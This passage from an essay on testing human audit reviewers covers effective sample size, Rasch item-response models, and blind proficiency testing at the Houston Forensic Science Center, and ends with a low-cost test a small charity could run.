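A competence test should use many packets, even if many reviewers read each one. If thirty people each read the same ten clean packets, they produce 300 reviews, but those reviews show only how people respond to ten cases. If one clean packet in ten would mislead almost everyone, there is a 35% chance that a set of ten contains no such packet.

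A standard formula shows how much information is lost. If *m* people review each packet and the correlation between two people's errors on the same packet is ρ, then *N* reviews are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 reviews of ten packets are worth about 44, and no number of extra reviewers could raise that above 50. Giving five people each of 60 packets also takes 300 reviews, but these are worth about 167.

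This helps explain the wide interval for the AUROC in Shenoy's experiment (0.37 to 0.77), where 104 audits covered only 22 packets. If all the audits had been independent, the interval would have been roughly 0.48 to 0.70. The experiment was therefore about as informative as 30 independent audits.

Houston's firearms record has a similar weakness. The 558 conclusions come from 51 cases, and the same bullet could appear in several comparisons. Only 143 of the comparisons involved items from different guns, where a false identification was possible. Even if those comparisons had been independent, a record of no errors would be consistent with a false-identification rate of about 2%.

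### Separating hard packets from weak reviewers

If reviewers read different packets, a low score may only mean that someone got the hard ones. Item-response models, which examiners in education use to compare students who sat different tests, estimate the difficulty of each packet and the skill of each reviewer together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

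1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

where θ is the reviewer's skill and *b* is the packet's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%.

If two reviewers both score 80%, one on easy packets (*b* = −1) and the other on hard ones (*b* = 1), the model estimates their skills at about 0.4 and 2.4. On a packet of medium difficulty (*b* = 0), the first would be right 60% of the time and the second 92%.

The model can separate reviewer skill from packet difficulty only if reviewers have packets in common. If good reviewers often miss a packet, the model rates it as hard and scores anyone who gets it right more highly. If two groups share no packets, we can't tell whether one had weaker reviewers or harder packets. Rotating packets among the panels provides the overlap.

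Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, fitted the Rasch model to the FBI's 2011 fingerprint data. Examiners with raw scores between 94% and 96% differed substantially in estimated skill. The commercial tests that laboratories buy would not have revealed this, because they usually contain about a dozen easy items and most people get all of them right.

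A single skill score can hide the error an organisation cares about most. One examiner who had made a false identification still scored relatively high in Luby and colleagues' model because they seldom made the opposite mistake. For audits, it would be better to estimate skill separately for clean packets and violations. The model also needs many reviewers and packets, so a panel of three can't use it alone, but several organisations could share a set of packets and fit the model to all their reviewers' answers.

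### Slipping test cases into ordinary work

People may work more carefully when they know they are taking a test. In a 1977 American study that Hundl and colleagues describe, laboratories seemed to make more errors of both kinds on samples they didn't know were tests.

The Houston Forensic Science Center began hiding test cases among its real ones in 2015. Its quality staff invent suspects and case numbers, prepare the evidence and submit it through the police property room. Police officers let the staff use their names on the requests, and the staff warn each officer so that a call from an analyst won't expose the test. By the end of 2018 they had submitted 973 cases, and analysts had completed 901. The analysts knew they were taking part in a check in 40 of those, and they recognised 51 of the other 861 (about 6%) as tests.

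Analysts recognised tests from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat to be a police officer's, and a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. The centre gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. This encourages them to report their suspicions, which the testers need to know about, but it also makes them look for tests.

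Supplies cost the Houston Forensic Science Center about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood samples, compared with about $28,000 for the declared tests it bought from outside. Labour is the larger commitment, since Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. The centre's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) shows that it was still submitting 13 toxicology cases and six drug cases a month at the end of 2025.

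Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, but the standard was generous in places. A fingerprint case could pass even if the database search had failed to return the right person, which would count as a miss in an audit. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked the ticked box for requesting fingerprint work, so the centre added another check. Finding such faults may be more useful than measuring the pass rate.

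*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* presents Houston's programme as a breakthrough that will let the centre calculate error rates. That is realistic for blood tests, where cases are plentiful, but much less so for a small audit panel. Houston aims for test cases equal to 5% of its casework. At that rate, a panel that reviews 20 cases a month would get one test case a month and need 25 years to judge 300 clean packets.

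Covert packets would still show whether a panel behaves as it did in the declared test. The organisation would need someone outside the panel to keep the list of test packets and stop any finding on them from leading to a penalty. It would also need the cooperation of anyone named in a packet, because a reviewer might, for example, ring a manager to ask whether she approved a deletion.

### What a good score leaves open

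*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to checking the calibration of an instrument. Passing doesn't guarantee accurate measurements in the field, but failing undermines any claim to accuracy. A panel that does well on seeded packets may still struggle with real ones, which may be longer and stranger or contain violations the testers never thought of. It would help to have several people write the seeded packets and copy the structure of past incidents.

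The test's base rate may also change how reviewers behave. Half of the packets must contain violations to measure both error rates efficiently, but reviewers who expect that many may search harder and accuse more readily than they would at work. Testers can check for this by mixing covert packets into ordinary cases. Most of the covert packets should be clean so that they don't raise the base rate much.

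Feedback during a test helps auditors learn, which makes their competence harder to measure. Shenoy's auditors received feedback after every packet, so they had more training by the later audits. A test of competence should withhold the answers until the end, and training should use separate packets.

Reviewers can also learn the testers' habits, as Houston's analysts did with the neat handwriting. Testers should therefore retire packets after use and keep some that nobody has seen. Publishing a packet lets other researchers check it but makes it unsuitable for later tests, particularly if reviewers use AI tools. Shenoy and colleagues chose new research questions partly because a model may have been trained on the right answer to a published one. They have since released all their packets, so future models may be trained on those answers too.

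### A test that a small charity can afford

The charity can't write 300 packets, but it can test for the mistake its engineer made. It could prepare ten clean packets in which the log has a gap where the approval should be. A reviewer who treats such a gap as proof of a violation half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of clearing all ten.

A reviewer could also pass by answering "cannot tell" every time, so the charity should add ten packets in which the log is complete and the approval really is missing. Perfect scores on all 20 would still be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 26%, because only ten of the packets are clean. But a reviewer who fails the packets with gaps in the log needs training or shouldn't be on the panel, and the charity will have found this out before a real case depends on it.
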